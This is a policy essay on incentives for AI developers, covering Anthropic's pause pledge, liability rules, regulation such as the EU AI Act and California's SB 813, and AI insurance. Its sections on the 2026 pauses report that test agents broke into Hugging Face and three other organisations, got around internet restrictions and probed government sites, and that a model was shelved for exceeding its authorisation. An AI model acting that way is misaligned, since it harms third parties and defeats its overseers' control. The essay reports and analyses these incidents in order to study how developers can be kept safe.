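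### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A developer can put its reputation at stake by making a public promise. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause developing and releasing its models if they became too capable for its safeguards. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that this promise made it riskier for Anthropic's reputation to release a model without adequate safeguards. Such a release would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. Eleven other companies later adopted similar policies.

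The promise was weaker than many people thought. From the second version on, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own safeguards if a competitor was reaching the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

Anthropic dropped the general promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company admitted that this had not yet happened. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive saw no sense in making promises alone if "competitors are blazing ahead".

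Under the February version, Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models in two situations: when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case that its own is safe. It does not promise to delay in a close race against a careless rival. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July, so the terms may have been different when that summer's break-ins became public.

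The argument is convenient for Anthropic, and any company in a race could make it. But Williams and Freund describe a real defect in the old promise. Declaring a model dangerous could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. A negligence rule that judges a company only by what it knew creates much the same problem. Anthropic now promises to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, including its reasons for going ahead. Williams and Freund welcome this, but they note that Anthropic still largely judges itself. They also expect a report that admits to unacceptable risk to cause less alarm than a pause would have.

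The episode also shows how a company can escape a reputational penalty it set for itself. Anthropic lost some people's trust by changing the promise, but it made the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word.

### The pauses of 2026

That summer, both Anthropic and OpenAI did pause some of their work. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

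On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026). On 3 September, less than eight weeks after the break-in ended, it began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during its own security tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, said the company had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

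OpenAI paused again in September, this time more broadly. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company stopped a training run after an agent got around its internet restrictions on 20 September, and by 25 September it had said it would also pause other training and testing of its most capable models. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), instead connected the pause with agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

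News broke on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

### Why did they pause?

The summer's pauses came after the harm, even though Trout had already described a model committing cybercrimes during testing. If people could foresee the break-ins in general terms, and Anthropic's tests were misconfigured, the break-ins may have resulted from ordinary mistakes and involved no responsibility gap. The events are therefore better evidence of how developers respond to public embarrassment than of how they treat harm that is nobody's fault.

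Hugging Face had no part in the test that harmed it, so on Trout's account OpenAI's customers had little reason to punish the company. Reports of OpenAI's revenue suggest that they didn't. In August, The Business Times's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026) put annualised revenue above $40 billion. At the end of September, Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) put it at nearly $70 billion, though it relied on unnamed sources. But these figures don't show that OpenAI had nothing to fear, because customers might have left if it had carried on as before, and a company that pauses to keep its customers' trust may never lose any revenue.

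Fear of lawsuits could explain the pauses just as well. Hugging Face knew within weeks whose agents had attacked it and could afford lawyers, whereas a pedestrian may never learn why a robot turned in behind a hedge. Both companies may also have expected stricter regulation if they did nothing.

The companies' managers may have paused because they thought it was right. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to coordinate the pace of progress. Conviction alone doesn't easily explain why the companies waited until after the break-ins, since managers who already believed in the danger could have paused earlier. But the break-ins could have persuaded them that the danger was more likely than they had thought.

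Anthropic refused in February to promise to pause alone, then paused some of its training for several weeks that summer. Both decisions fit a company that will make some sacrifices for safety but won't give up its competitive position. The pause was a much smaller sacrifice than stopping until a model is safe, and Anthropic's main rival also paused some training that summer.

The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra looks most like care taken before any harm, since OpenAI gave up a planned release because of its own tests. Even here, the motive is unclear. A model that exceeds its instructions would endanger its users, so OpenAI had an ordinary commercial reason to hold it back. The news also came while officials were investigating the company, and a day before it signed a voluntary White House accord on safety controls.

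Better evidence would come from cases where a developer privately found a danger that outsiders were unlikely to discover. If the developer still paused, fear for its reputation would be a poor explanation. But outsiders rarely hear about such cases, and a developer that publicises one may be doing so to help its reputation.

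## Can regulation replace blame?

A developer that fears only for its reputation can skip a precaution if outsiders will never notice. A regulator can send an inspector to check, without waiting for an accident or finding anyone to blame for one. If the law requires the delivery-robot company to check newly learned routes, and an inspector finds forty robots using unchecked routes, the regulator can fine the company or take the robots off the street immediately. The regulator only has to show that the company skipped a required check, not that it could have foreseen the shortcut behind the hedge.

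The fine has to be large enough, though. The route check costs $200 per robot per year. If inspectors catch a missing check one year in ten, the fine must exceed $2,000 per robot for skipping the check to cost more, on average, than doing it. In general, a company that cares only about money obeys a rule when qF is greater than c, where q is the chance of getting caught, F is the fine and c is the cost of obeying. This condition doesn't depend on the injury or on what the company knew about it.

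Regulation answers the incentive claim for precautions that a rule names. But the claim was strongest for precautions that nobody would blame a developer for skipping, and a rule can require one of these, such as the route check, only if someone at the regulator has thought of it.

### Shavell's four tests

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four factors for choosing between rules enforced before harm occurs and lawsuits afterwards: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay for the harm, whether they would escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. Sarel, in *Restraining ChatGPT*, applies these factors to generative AI and finds that three tend to favour liability.

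Whoever knows more about a precaution should decide whether it is worth taking. Sarel thinks this favours liability, because developers know their own code and the technology changes faster than officials can follow. A regulator might demand $3m of tests where $2m would be best, while a developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to work out the right amount to spend. Shavell makes an exception for general knowledge that no single firm would pay to produce. Sarel thinks this exception is weak for AI, since each developer probably builds its own algorithm. That may be true of the largest developers, but many companies now build products on a model that someone else trained, and those products share the model's faults.

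The second test is whether developers can pay for the harm they cause. The start-up that skipped testing because it could never pay for a $50m accident would test its robots if it needed a licence to put them on the street. Sarel says the second test favours liability only if developers can compensate victims, and expects moderate losses when, for example, a lawyer passes on bad advice from ChatGPT to a client. No developer could pay for a catastrophe, so in that case the test favours regulation.

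Fines don't solve the problem of companies that cannot pay damages, because those companies may not be able to pay a fine either. Faure and colleagues note that regulators rely mainly on fines, and that withdrawing a licence may work better against a firm with few assets. They think only criminal law, with the threat of prison, can deter in every case. A prison sentence normally requires a culpable person, but that could be a manager who knowingly ordered tests skipped, even if nobody could have predicted the accident that followed.

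Sarel finds that the third test favours regulation, because many injurers would escape lawsuits. A chatbot's false information can spread so widely that no single victim has lost enough to sue. A system that keeps learning may also have corrected its fault by the time of the trial, so the victim would have to reconstruct an earlier version to prove the fault, whereas an inspector can examine the version running today.

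Liability usually costs less than regulation, since courts are needed only after harm, while a regulator has to inspect safe companies as well as dangerous ones. Sarel adds that AI companies could avoid regulation by moving their servers to a country with laxer rules. This matters less if the rules apply to whatever a company sells in a market, wherever its computers are, as they do in the European Union. Regulation can also be fairly cheap to administer. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports a state agency's estimate that enrolling AI auditors would cost it $5m to $10m a year under that version of the bill, not counting what the auditors and developers would spend. Liability can be expensive too, even for a company that wins in court. DuPont spent about $4m a year for ten years on lawsuits over jaw implants, although it won all of them.

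The tests therefore give different answers for different AI systems. Lawsuits may be enough for a lawyer's chatbot, at least if the victims can find out what went wrong. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983), the working paper behind the 1984 article, concludes that the state should directly constrain significant hazards to health or the environment. A model that could help someone start an epidemic seems to be such a hazard.

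### Who sees a new danger first?

Regulators have a clear advantage in investigating unknown risks because they can do the research once for everybody. A regulator could run the navigation-model test that none of the five companies would pay for alone, and write a rule based on the results. Faure and colleagues see this as a strong argument for regulation when a danger is known to science but not to every firm. They add that a regulator's mistake affects every firm at once.

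Their argument is weaker for dangers that nobody has discovered. The people who work with a product every day are likely to notice odd behaviour first. Faure and colleagues think a public agency is unlikely to go looking for new risks, though it might commission some studies. They quote the economists Jörg Finsinger and Jürgen Simon, who say that firms are the first to collect hints, and then evidence, of such risks. An official would not know about the robots' near misses at the car park exit unless the company told her.

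A regulator can still make rules that guard against surprises in general. It could limit the company to fifty robots in a district for the first twelve weeks, and require it to log every near miss and keep a switch that stops the whole fleet. The regulator wouldn't need to know about the shortcut to require any of these precautions. It would have little evidence for choosing fifty robots or twelve weeks, but it could change the numbers after the first near miss. A court usually has to wait for an injury and a lawsuit.

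### Using both

Faure and colleagues recommend a "smart mix" of regulation and liability. The regulator needs information from firms, and liability gives firms a reason to find it. The regulator can then share what one firm has learned with the others, and its experts can help judges decide what a careful firm would have done.

Another argument for combining regulation and liability doesn't depend on discovering anything new. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) assumes that the regulator lacks perfect information about the risks and that firms sometimes escape paying for harm, so neither method is enough by itself. An example with invented figures shows how each can make up for the other's shortcomings.

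Suppose one robot company works in a busy city and another in quiet towns. Each can spend nothing, $1m or $2m on tests. In the city, the expected harm is $8m with no tests, $5m with $1m of tests and $3m with $2m of tests. In the towns, it is $2.4m, $1.2m and $0.9m. The combined cost of tests and harm is lowest if the city company spends $2m and the town company spends $1m. But the regulator can't tell which company is which, so it has to set the same minimum spending on tests for both. Each company also expects to pay for only 60% of the harm it causes.

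| Rule | City company spends | Town company spends | Total cost, including harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $2m | Nothing | $7.4m |
| $1m minimum alone | $1m | $1m | $8.2m |
| $2m minimum alone | $2m | $2m | $7.9m |
| Liability and a $1m minimum | $2m | $1m | $7.2m |

With both methods in place, the minimum makes the town company run some tests, and the threat of lawsuits makes the city company go beyond the minimum. Sarel quotes Shavell's result that the best minimum is lower with lawsuits than without them.

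Sarel is less sure about combining regulation with liability. A regulator may do less if it thinks lawsuits already deter firms. Lawsuits also add legal costs, which raise prices and may drive out small developers. The example gives these doubts some support, because the mix costs only $0.2m less than liability alone, and running the regulator could easily cost more than that. A mix makes more sense where many victims never sue or where the harm could bankrupt the developer.

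### What current rules require

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. Suppliers of the most powerful models must test them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", keep them secure and report serious incidents. A supplier that skips the tests breaks the law even if its model never hurts anyone.

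The Act partly covers harm that nobody foresaw. Its definition of systemic risk includes "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harmful effects, so a supplier has to deal with an unforeseen danger once it has appeared. Before then, the duty covers only what the supplier could reasonably foresee, although tests for familiar dangers sometimes reveal others.

The robot company may instead come under the Act's separate duties for high-risk systems. Sarel notes that the proposed Act would have required records over such a system's whole life, which preserves evidence. This requirement would also make it harder for a developer to stay ignorant by keeping no logs. But legislators have postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports.

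American rules come mostly from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework for their most advanced models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 goes further in checking compliance by requiring annual audits from 2028.

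California's governor signed two bills about auditors on 9 September 2026. AB 1405, whose signing is recorded in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), concerns their registration. An earlier version also set minimum standards for audits (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2025). SB 813 gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in the risks of AI. A press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls this a first-in-the-nation framework (*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*), but the signed text does not require any developer to hire one of these auditors (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

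Audits may also miss unforeseen dangers. SB 813 describes a covered audit as one that checks the controls a developer needs to comply with state law. In California, that law mostly requires a developer to follow a plan it wrote itself. If the robot company's plan requires it to read its logs every week, an auditor can check whether anyone did, but if the plan doesn't mention logs, the company can pass the audit without knowing what its robots learned.

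The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker still because it is voluntary. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but a company could dismiss its auditor without breaking the law. F in the earlier condition is therefore zero, so a company that cares only about money has no reason to comply unless breaking its promise would lose it customers or lead to stricter rules. A victim's lawyer might still use the accord to show what a reasonable developer does.

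### When the regulator hears late

A regulator that relies on reports can be months behind events. In September 2026, the Australian government learned of an AI incident from June involving access to a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Until then, officials had no reason to investigate or to check whether other portals were exposed.

The two dates don't show whether the developer kept quiet about the incident or hadn't noticed it, and the remedy depends on which it was. A deadline like New York's, with a penalty for missing it, helps when a developer delays reporting, but not when it hasn't looked for incidents and so doesn't know there is anything to report. Hugging Face disclosed that it had been broken into before OpenAI had found that its own agents were probably behind the attack.

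Reporting rules may even discourage companies from looking for problems. If one robot company reads its logs and reports thirty near misses, while another keeps no logs and reports none, inspectors may focus on the first. Judging a company only by what it knew creates a similar problem. Regulators can reduce it by requiring logs and by treating a suspiciously empty report as a reason to inspect. They need staff who can read the logs to do this.

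### Capture and box-ticking

*Capture* occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Faure and colleagues think it is especially likely when risks are unknown. The companies in an industry are often few and well organised, while the public would have to spend a great deal to discover that a regulator had not done research it should have done. Opponents can read a published rule that lobbyists have weakened, but they may find no record of a study that lobbyists persuaded an agency not to start.

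The economist Gary Becker argued that competing interest groups can keep regulation close to what is best for everyone. Faure and colleagues doubt that enough opposition will form when a risk is unknown, presumably because people don't organise against dangers they haven't heard of. They suggest letting outsiders challenge a regulator's refusal to investigate, and keeping liability as a backstop, so that an injured child's family can still sue if a captured regulator overlooks a missing test.

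The history of SB 813 gives some support to both sides. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an early version in which private bodies would have certified AI systems, and certified developers would have had a defence against lawsuits. Fathom, the organisation sponsoring the bill, hoped to become a certifier and thought only a handful of bodies were qualified. Certifiers would have audited their own independence from the industry. But the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which are rarely allies, opposed the bill, and the signed version omits the defence against lawsuits. It lets an auditor charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the fee cannot depend on the result. A company could still choose a more lenient auditor the following year.

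Standards can also go out of date. BSA, a software industry group, objected that SB 813 risked favouring particular methods and benchmarks too early. BSA has its own reasons to oppose standards, but the danger is real. If a rule requires twelve weeks of simulated driving, companies will simulate twelve weeks, even after robots begin to learn their worst behaviour in week thirty. Producing the required documents may also leave engineers less time to investigate anomalies.

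SB 813 partly addresses this problem by requiring the agency to review its criteria regularly. Legislators can also require a result or a process instead of a particular test. For example, a company can't meet the European duty to assess systemic risks just by running a fixed list of tests. But proving that a company assessed its risks badly is harder than proving that it skipped a test. The regulator then has to decide how much searching for risks is reasonable, as courts struggle to do in negligence cases, though the regulator can at least decide before the system is released.

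### When compliance becomes an excuse

Some legislators would exempt developers that follow the rules from liability for harm they still cause. Sarel warns, following Shavell, that firms would then do just enough to comply. In the example of the two robot companies, the city company spends $2m on tests because it fears lawsuits. If meeting the $1m minimum protected it from lawsuits, it would spend only $1m, and the total cost would rise from $7.2m to $8.2m. With this defence, combining regulation and liability would be no better than the $1m minimum alone.

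A compliance defence weakens the incentive to take precautions most where the rules did not anticipate the harm. Under strict liability, the robot company spent $2m on monitoring and a staged release because these safeguards cut its expected damages from unknown hazards by $3m. If the rules require only tests for familiar dangers, and passing them gives complete protection from liability, the safeguards save the company nothing. When an unforeseeable accident then leaves a responsibility gap, the developer owes no damages because it followed every rule.

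The first version of SB 813 came close to this. Certification at the time of the injury would have been a complete defence to claims for personal injury and property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The Judiciary Committee's analysis objected that immunity discourages careful planning and leaves victims to absorb losses they are not responsible for.

Its supporters could reply that developers would have had to earn the protection. Certifiers were supposed to demand "heightened care", including checks after release, and reports of any risks that developers detected. The state could also have revoked a certifier's status if a system it certified caused significant harm, giving certifiers a reason to look for dangers outside their own lists. A developer might well take more care to gain immunity than to avoid a lawsuit that may never come. But once certified, it would be better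 off not discovering new dangers, since reporting one might lead to the loss of its certificate. The certifier would therefore have had to make the developer keep looking for them.

A later version replaced the defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The signed law contains neither the defence nor the presumption. An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, so a family can argue that the auditor never looked at learned routes. Failing to meet one of the law's standards also doesn't make a developer liable by itself. This avoids the opposite problem that worries Sarel, where firms take precautions that aren't worth their cost just to stay out of court.

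How much an audit protects a company from liability depends on how much weight judges and juries give it. If the company would otherwise always pay for unforeseen harm, and an audit reduces its chance of paying to p, the safeguards save it an expected $3m × p and cost $2m, so it buys them only if p is more than two-thirds. Even an audit that is not conclusive could therefore lead the company to skip worthwhile precautions, if juries usually treated it as proof that the company had been careful enough.

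## Can insurance replace blame?

An auditor under California's SB 813 earns the same fee whatever the audit finds, and loses nothing if a company's robots later hurt someone. An insurer that covers the robots has to pay for each accident, so it has a reason to find out how dangerous they are. It can also charge a careless company more without blaming anybody.

But liability insurance covers only what the policyholder legally owes. In Berlin, the robot company's insurer has a reason to offer a discount for a more thorough search, but in Denver it doesn't, because the company probably owes nothing there for a dangerous route that a careful review missed. Insurance can only pass on an incentive that the law has created. The child's parents could buy their own accident insurance, which would pay for her treatment but wouldn't make the company any more careful.

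### What the premium rewards

The company that trains separate software for each city can spend up to $3m on tests to prevent a $50m accident, and the best choice is $2m. The table repeats the company's expected losses, in millions of dollars, and adds its total cost under two insurance policies that cover the whole loss. The last column shows the expected cost to a start-up with $15m and no insurance.

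| Spent on tests | Expected loss | Cost with a flat $5m premium | Cost when the premium equals the expected loss | Cost to an uninsured start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 7 | 3.5 | 2.45 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 8 | 4.25 | 3.375 |

With a flat premium, tests only add to the company's costs, so it runs none. It would have spent $2m on them if it had no insurance and could pay for the accident itself. Economists use the term *moral hazard* for this tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. Lowering the premium wouldn't solve the problem. If the insurer charged $1.5m, the right price for a company that spends $2m on tests, the company would still skip them and the insurer would lose $3.5m on average.

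If the premium equals the expected loss given how much the company tests, the company again spends $2m on testing. To set that premium, the insurer has to see the tests and know how much they reduce the expected loss.

An insurer that can't see the tests can make the company bear part of each loss, called the deductible. In this example, the company would spend $2m on tests only if the deductible exceeded $33m, and would spend nothing if it were $10m. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, law professors who doubt that insurers make good regulators, argue that a deductible is just the absence of insurance. Trout replies that even a small deductible can have an outsized effect on behaviour. That seems likely for precautions that take little effort, such as reading a log, but not for $2m of tests.

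Insurers can also raise premiums after an accident. Bajtelsmit and Thistle note that liability policies commonly run for a year, so a client with a bad record may pay much more at renewal. This works for frequent accidents such as broken eggs and minor collisions, but a company that has one disaster in thirty years gives its insurer very little record on which to base a premium. Individual decision-makers may face even less financial pressure. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite a study that found only thirteen cases in twenty-five years in which outside directors had to pay damages out of their own pockets.

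The start-up won't buy insurance unless it is made to. It can expect to lose $1.5m if it runs no tests and buys no cover, whereas with a fair policy it would expect to pay at least $3.5m. If the law required cover and the premium depended on the start-up's precautions, it would spend $2m on tests. Legislators could instead require it to hold $50m in assets. That would restore the incentive without an insurer having to observe its precautions, but it would also keep out any firm that couldn't raise the money.

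### Insurance against finding out

Insurance can also remove a company's reason to look for hidden hazards. Bajtelsmit and Thistle study people who dislike risk and don't know how much harm they might cause. Liability gives these people a reason to find out if they are uninsured, but it may not if they have insurance, whether the rule is strict liability or negligence.

Suppose a family owns a robot company that is worth $120m and is strictly liable for harm its robots cause. There is a 5% chance that the robots contain a hazard that would cause $100m of harm. A free test would reveal the hazard, and recalling the robots would then cost $90m. Without insurance, the family would run the test, because a 5% chance of losing $90m is better than a 5% chance of losing $100m. With insurance, it can skip the test, pay a fair premium of $5m and avoid any large loss. Testing would cut its average cost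 to $4.5m, but would also bring a 5% chance of a $90m recall, which is three-quarters of the company's value. Many families would rather pay the premium than run the test.

The effect is much weaker when the remedy is cheap. If the recall cost $10m, testing would cut the average cost from $5m to $0.5m, and nearly any developer would test. The effect should also be weaker for a large developer whose shareholders own many other companies. An insurer that knows the test exists can also refuse to cover a company that hasn't run it.

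### When insurers make companies safer

Besides setting prices, insurers can inspect a client, insist on safeguards, pay for research and lobby for stricter rules. American car insurers, for example, jointly fund an institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when such efforts outweigh the moral hazard that the cover creates. If a company already takes the right amount of care, insurance can't improve its precautions and may weaken them. Insurance is therefore best suited to companies whose incentives are already poor. Trout works for a company that sells insurance for AI agents, so he has an interest in the conclusion, though the company did not finance his article.

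He thinks the leading AI developers are good candidates, mainly for catastrophes that hurt people who are not their customers. Besides the race for market share and developers' shared reputation, he points to the tendency of start-up founders to be optimistic and overconfident. Competition can select for these traits. The winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value, and the developer that releases the most powerful system first may likewise be the one that most underestimated its dangers. Insurers, by contrast, have had a century or more to learn to charge extra when they are unsure.

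Insurers work harder to prevent losses when they have a few large clients rather than thousands of small ones, and when the losses could threaten their own solvency. They do badly when harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, because by then the client may no longer exist. Specialist insurers tend to prevent more losses than general ones, and Trout's best examples are nearly all mutuals, which are insurers owned by their policyholders. Competition can discourage prevention because, as Abraham and Schwarcz point out, if one insurer pays to make a client safer, a rival can take the benefit by offering that client a lower premium.

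The evidence that insurance makes people more careful is mixed. In one American study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer. Studies of oil spills and leaking storage tanks suggest that insurance reduced the harm, but studies of routine pollution found a weak benefit at best and sometimes more pollution. Cohen and Dehejia estimated that deaths on American roads rose as more drivers bought insurance, a sign that moral hazard can outweigh insurers' efforts to reduce risk.

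### The record of cyber insurance

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw a less hopeful lesson from cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and similar incidents. According to Trout, they expect that insurers will struggle to tell safe AI developers from dangerous ones and will base premiums on easily checked facts, such as a company's size and industry.

A premium of that kind would charge the robot company $5m per city however much it tested, so it would run no tests. Trout replies that crude premiums can still correct the activity level, because the company pays more for each city it enters. But the correction would be rough. If a city were worth $4m to the company before tests and accidents, it would be worth entering with $2m of tests, since tests and accidents together would cost $3.5m. The company would stay out, however, because the premium would be $5m.

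An insurer that can't measure how much a precaution helps can still require it. Cyber insurers often refuse to cover a company that lets staff log in with only a password. An insurer could similarly require $2m of tests and then charge a $1.5m premium, which would bring the company back to the best choice.

Liability insurers can also save money without making anyone safer. Schwarcz and Wolff found that cyber insurers help clients reduce their liability by hiring lawyers who conceal damaging information. What a company tells its lawyers is usually confidential, so if lawyers run the investigation after an attack, the findings may never reach a court or other companies with the same weakness. A robot company's insurer might likewise prefer that nobody write down why a robot caused an accident.

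*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim, and that they pool their incident data. It also proposes that the American government clarify liability and set up an anonymous reporting database like the one NASA runs for aviation. It cites as a precedent the Closed Claims Project, which used pooled data on medical malpractice to develop best practices and helped to sharply reduce deaths.

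But under negligence, a forensic report may give a victim's lawyer the only proof that the company was careless, so an insurer that demands one may have to pay a claim it could have avoided. Under strict liability, the company pays once the victim shows that its robot caused the injury. The insurer may still want to hide the cause, but it has no need to hide carelessness. This is one reason Trout thinks strict liability suits insurance better. Another of his reasons applies when a single insurer covers a whole industry. If courts judge care by industry practice, that insurer may not want better safety methods to spread, because they would raise the standard that all its clients have to meet.

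### Pricing what nobody has imagined

Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks of 11 September cost insurers $32.5 billion. Afterwards many excluded terrorism, and O'Hare Airport in Chicago paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover.

Life insurers had planned for epidemics and came through Covid fairly well, while insurers that covered businesses against interruption had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Trout concludes that insurers can price a danger reasonably well once they have thought of it, even with little data, but fail badly when they have not. He adds that governments and markets failed to foresee these events too.

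Harm that nobody foresaw often falls into that second group. The insurer would not have charged the robot company for the risk of the shortcut across the car park, because the insurer hadn't foreseen it either. It could still charge for unforeseen harm in general. An insurer with fifty such clients can learn from all their releases, while each company has only its own to learn from. The insurer could also offer a discount for a staged release.

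This works only if past surprises help predict future ones. For AI agents, Trout and colleagues think records of past claims will go out of date too fast, because the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months. They suggest basing prices partly on how well a system performs in tests. Those prices would reflect the current system more closely, but they wouldn't account for risks that nobody thought to test for.

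### What nuclear insurance shows

American utilities were mostly unwilling to build nuclear power stations until they could get affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 solved this by making operators buy cover, concentrating liability on them and promising government money for losses above the limit. Insurers pooled their funds in a joint body, now called American Nuclear Insurers. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adds a surcharge for those it thinks less safe. According to Trout, its ratings correlate with the safety regulator's reports.

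The insurers also seem to have judged the risk better than the government did. In 1981, researchers calculated from the premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of reactor operation. The latest report commissioned by the government had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 study of what actually happened supported the insurers' estimate.

Nuclear insurance is the best evidence that insurers can price a rare catastrophe, but engineers knew what a meltdown was before any plant had one, and a reactor doesn't learn new behaviour after it opens. Insurance also didn't prevent the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which the same insurers already covered. The operators formed a mutual insurer only after the accident, and it later began to set its premiums using inspections by the operators' own institute. The original insurers have also been careful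 about how much they risk, and the most they will pay has not risen much since 1957 after adjusting for inflation.

### What insurers cover now

Most insurance coverage for AI accidents is unintended. Trout and colleagues report that the great majority of the risk from AI agents falls under ordinary policies for cyber attacks, professional mistakes and general liability, which insurers did not price for it. Their group includes researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic and employees of insurers and brokers, who would gain from a larger market. Not every author endorses every claim. They cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their clients managed AI risk adequately. But in a separate survey, only one business in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

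When a policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer can't use the premium to reward a company for using AI carefully. Insurers have begun to correct this omission by excluding AI losses. In late 2025, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, was about to introduce exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Policies already tend to exclude the largest disasters, such as the failure of a power grid.

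An insurance exclusion gives a rich developer more reason to take care, because the developer then has to bear the loss itself. When a start-up loses its cover, however, its victims bear whatever it can't pay.

Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Trout lists his own employer, the start-ups Armilla AI and Testudo, and established firms such as Chubb and Munich Re. These policies cover small and medium-sized accidents that harm customers, which developers already have commercial reasons to prevent. He thinks it is too early to say whether the policies have made anyone safer.

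Trout and colleagues say insurers should find out what safeguards a client's AI system has and whether the staff understand it, have experts attack it to look for weaknesses, and repeat the tests while the policy runs. They think companies could buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if the industry builds the shared data and standards this needs. For now, they advise insurers to exclude losses caused by a failure in an underlying AI model. Three developers supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. Under this exclusion, a business that uses a faulty model would have no insurance against the fault, and the insurer would have no reason to press the model's developer to fix it.

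### A mandate for the largest developers

Trout thinks the market won't insure against catastrophes by itself, and proposes that legislators require developers to buy this insurance. His mandate would apply only to the few developers of the most advanced models and only to specified catastrophes. Each developer would need cover of perhaps $2 billion or more, without the usual exclusions for biological weapons or failing infrastructure. A developer could not meet the requirement with a *captive*, an insurance company that it owns and that insures no one else, because a captive would share all the developer's biases.

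Insurers suggested to Trout that a few large firms might offer cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of that sum. He expects nobody to sell cover much above $500m. He would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurers form a joint body like the nuclear one if the developers didn't. Either body would probably be the only insurer in its market, so no rivals could benefit from its research. The developers could also lend engineers to a mutual.

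The premium for this cover would give developers little incentive to prevent the worst outcomes. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $1 billion for society, but only $200,000 for an insurer that has promised at most $2 billion. Even if the premium were accurate, eliminating the danger would lower it by no more than $200,000. Trout answers that precautions against smaller catastrophes should also help against larger ones, which is plausible but depends on the two having similar causes.

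The mandate's main effect would come from the insurer's power to refuse. A developer that couldn't get the required cover would have to stop, so the insurer would in practice be issuing licences. Like a regulator, it would have to decide how much searching for unknown dangers is enough, but with $2 billion of its own money at risk. A mutual would also belong to the companies it was judging. They would have a reason to be strict because they would share the cost of each other's disasters, but being lenient would save them all money in the short run. Trout would require a high financial rating to discourage them from charging too little. He also accepts that private supervision might crowd out public supervision.

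### Making rivals pay

Benjamin Gil Friedman has proposed *shared residual liability*, under which the leading AI firms would be collectively liable for any damages from a catastrophe that exceed what the responsible firm can pay. This would separate liability from blame almost completely, since a firm could owe billions for an accident in which it had no part.

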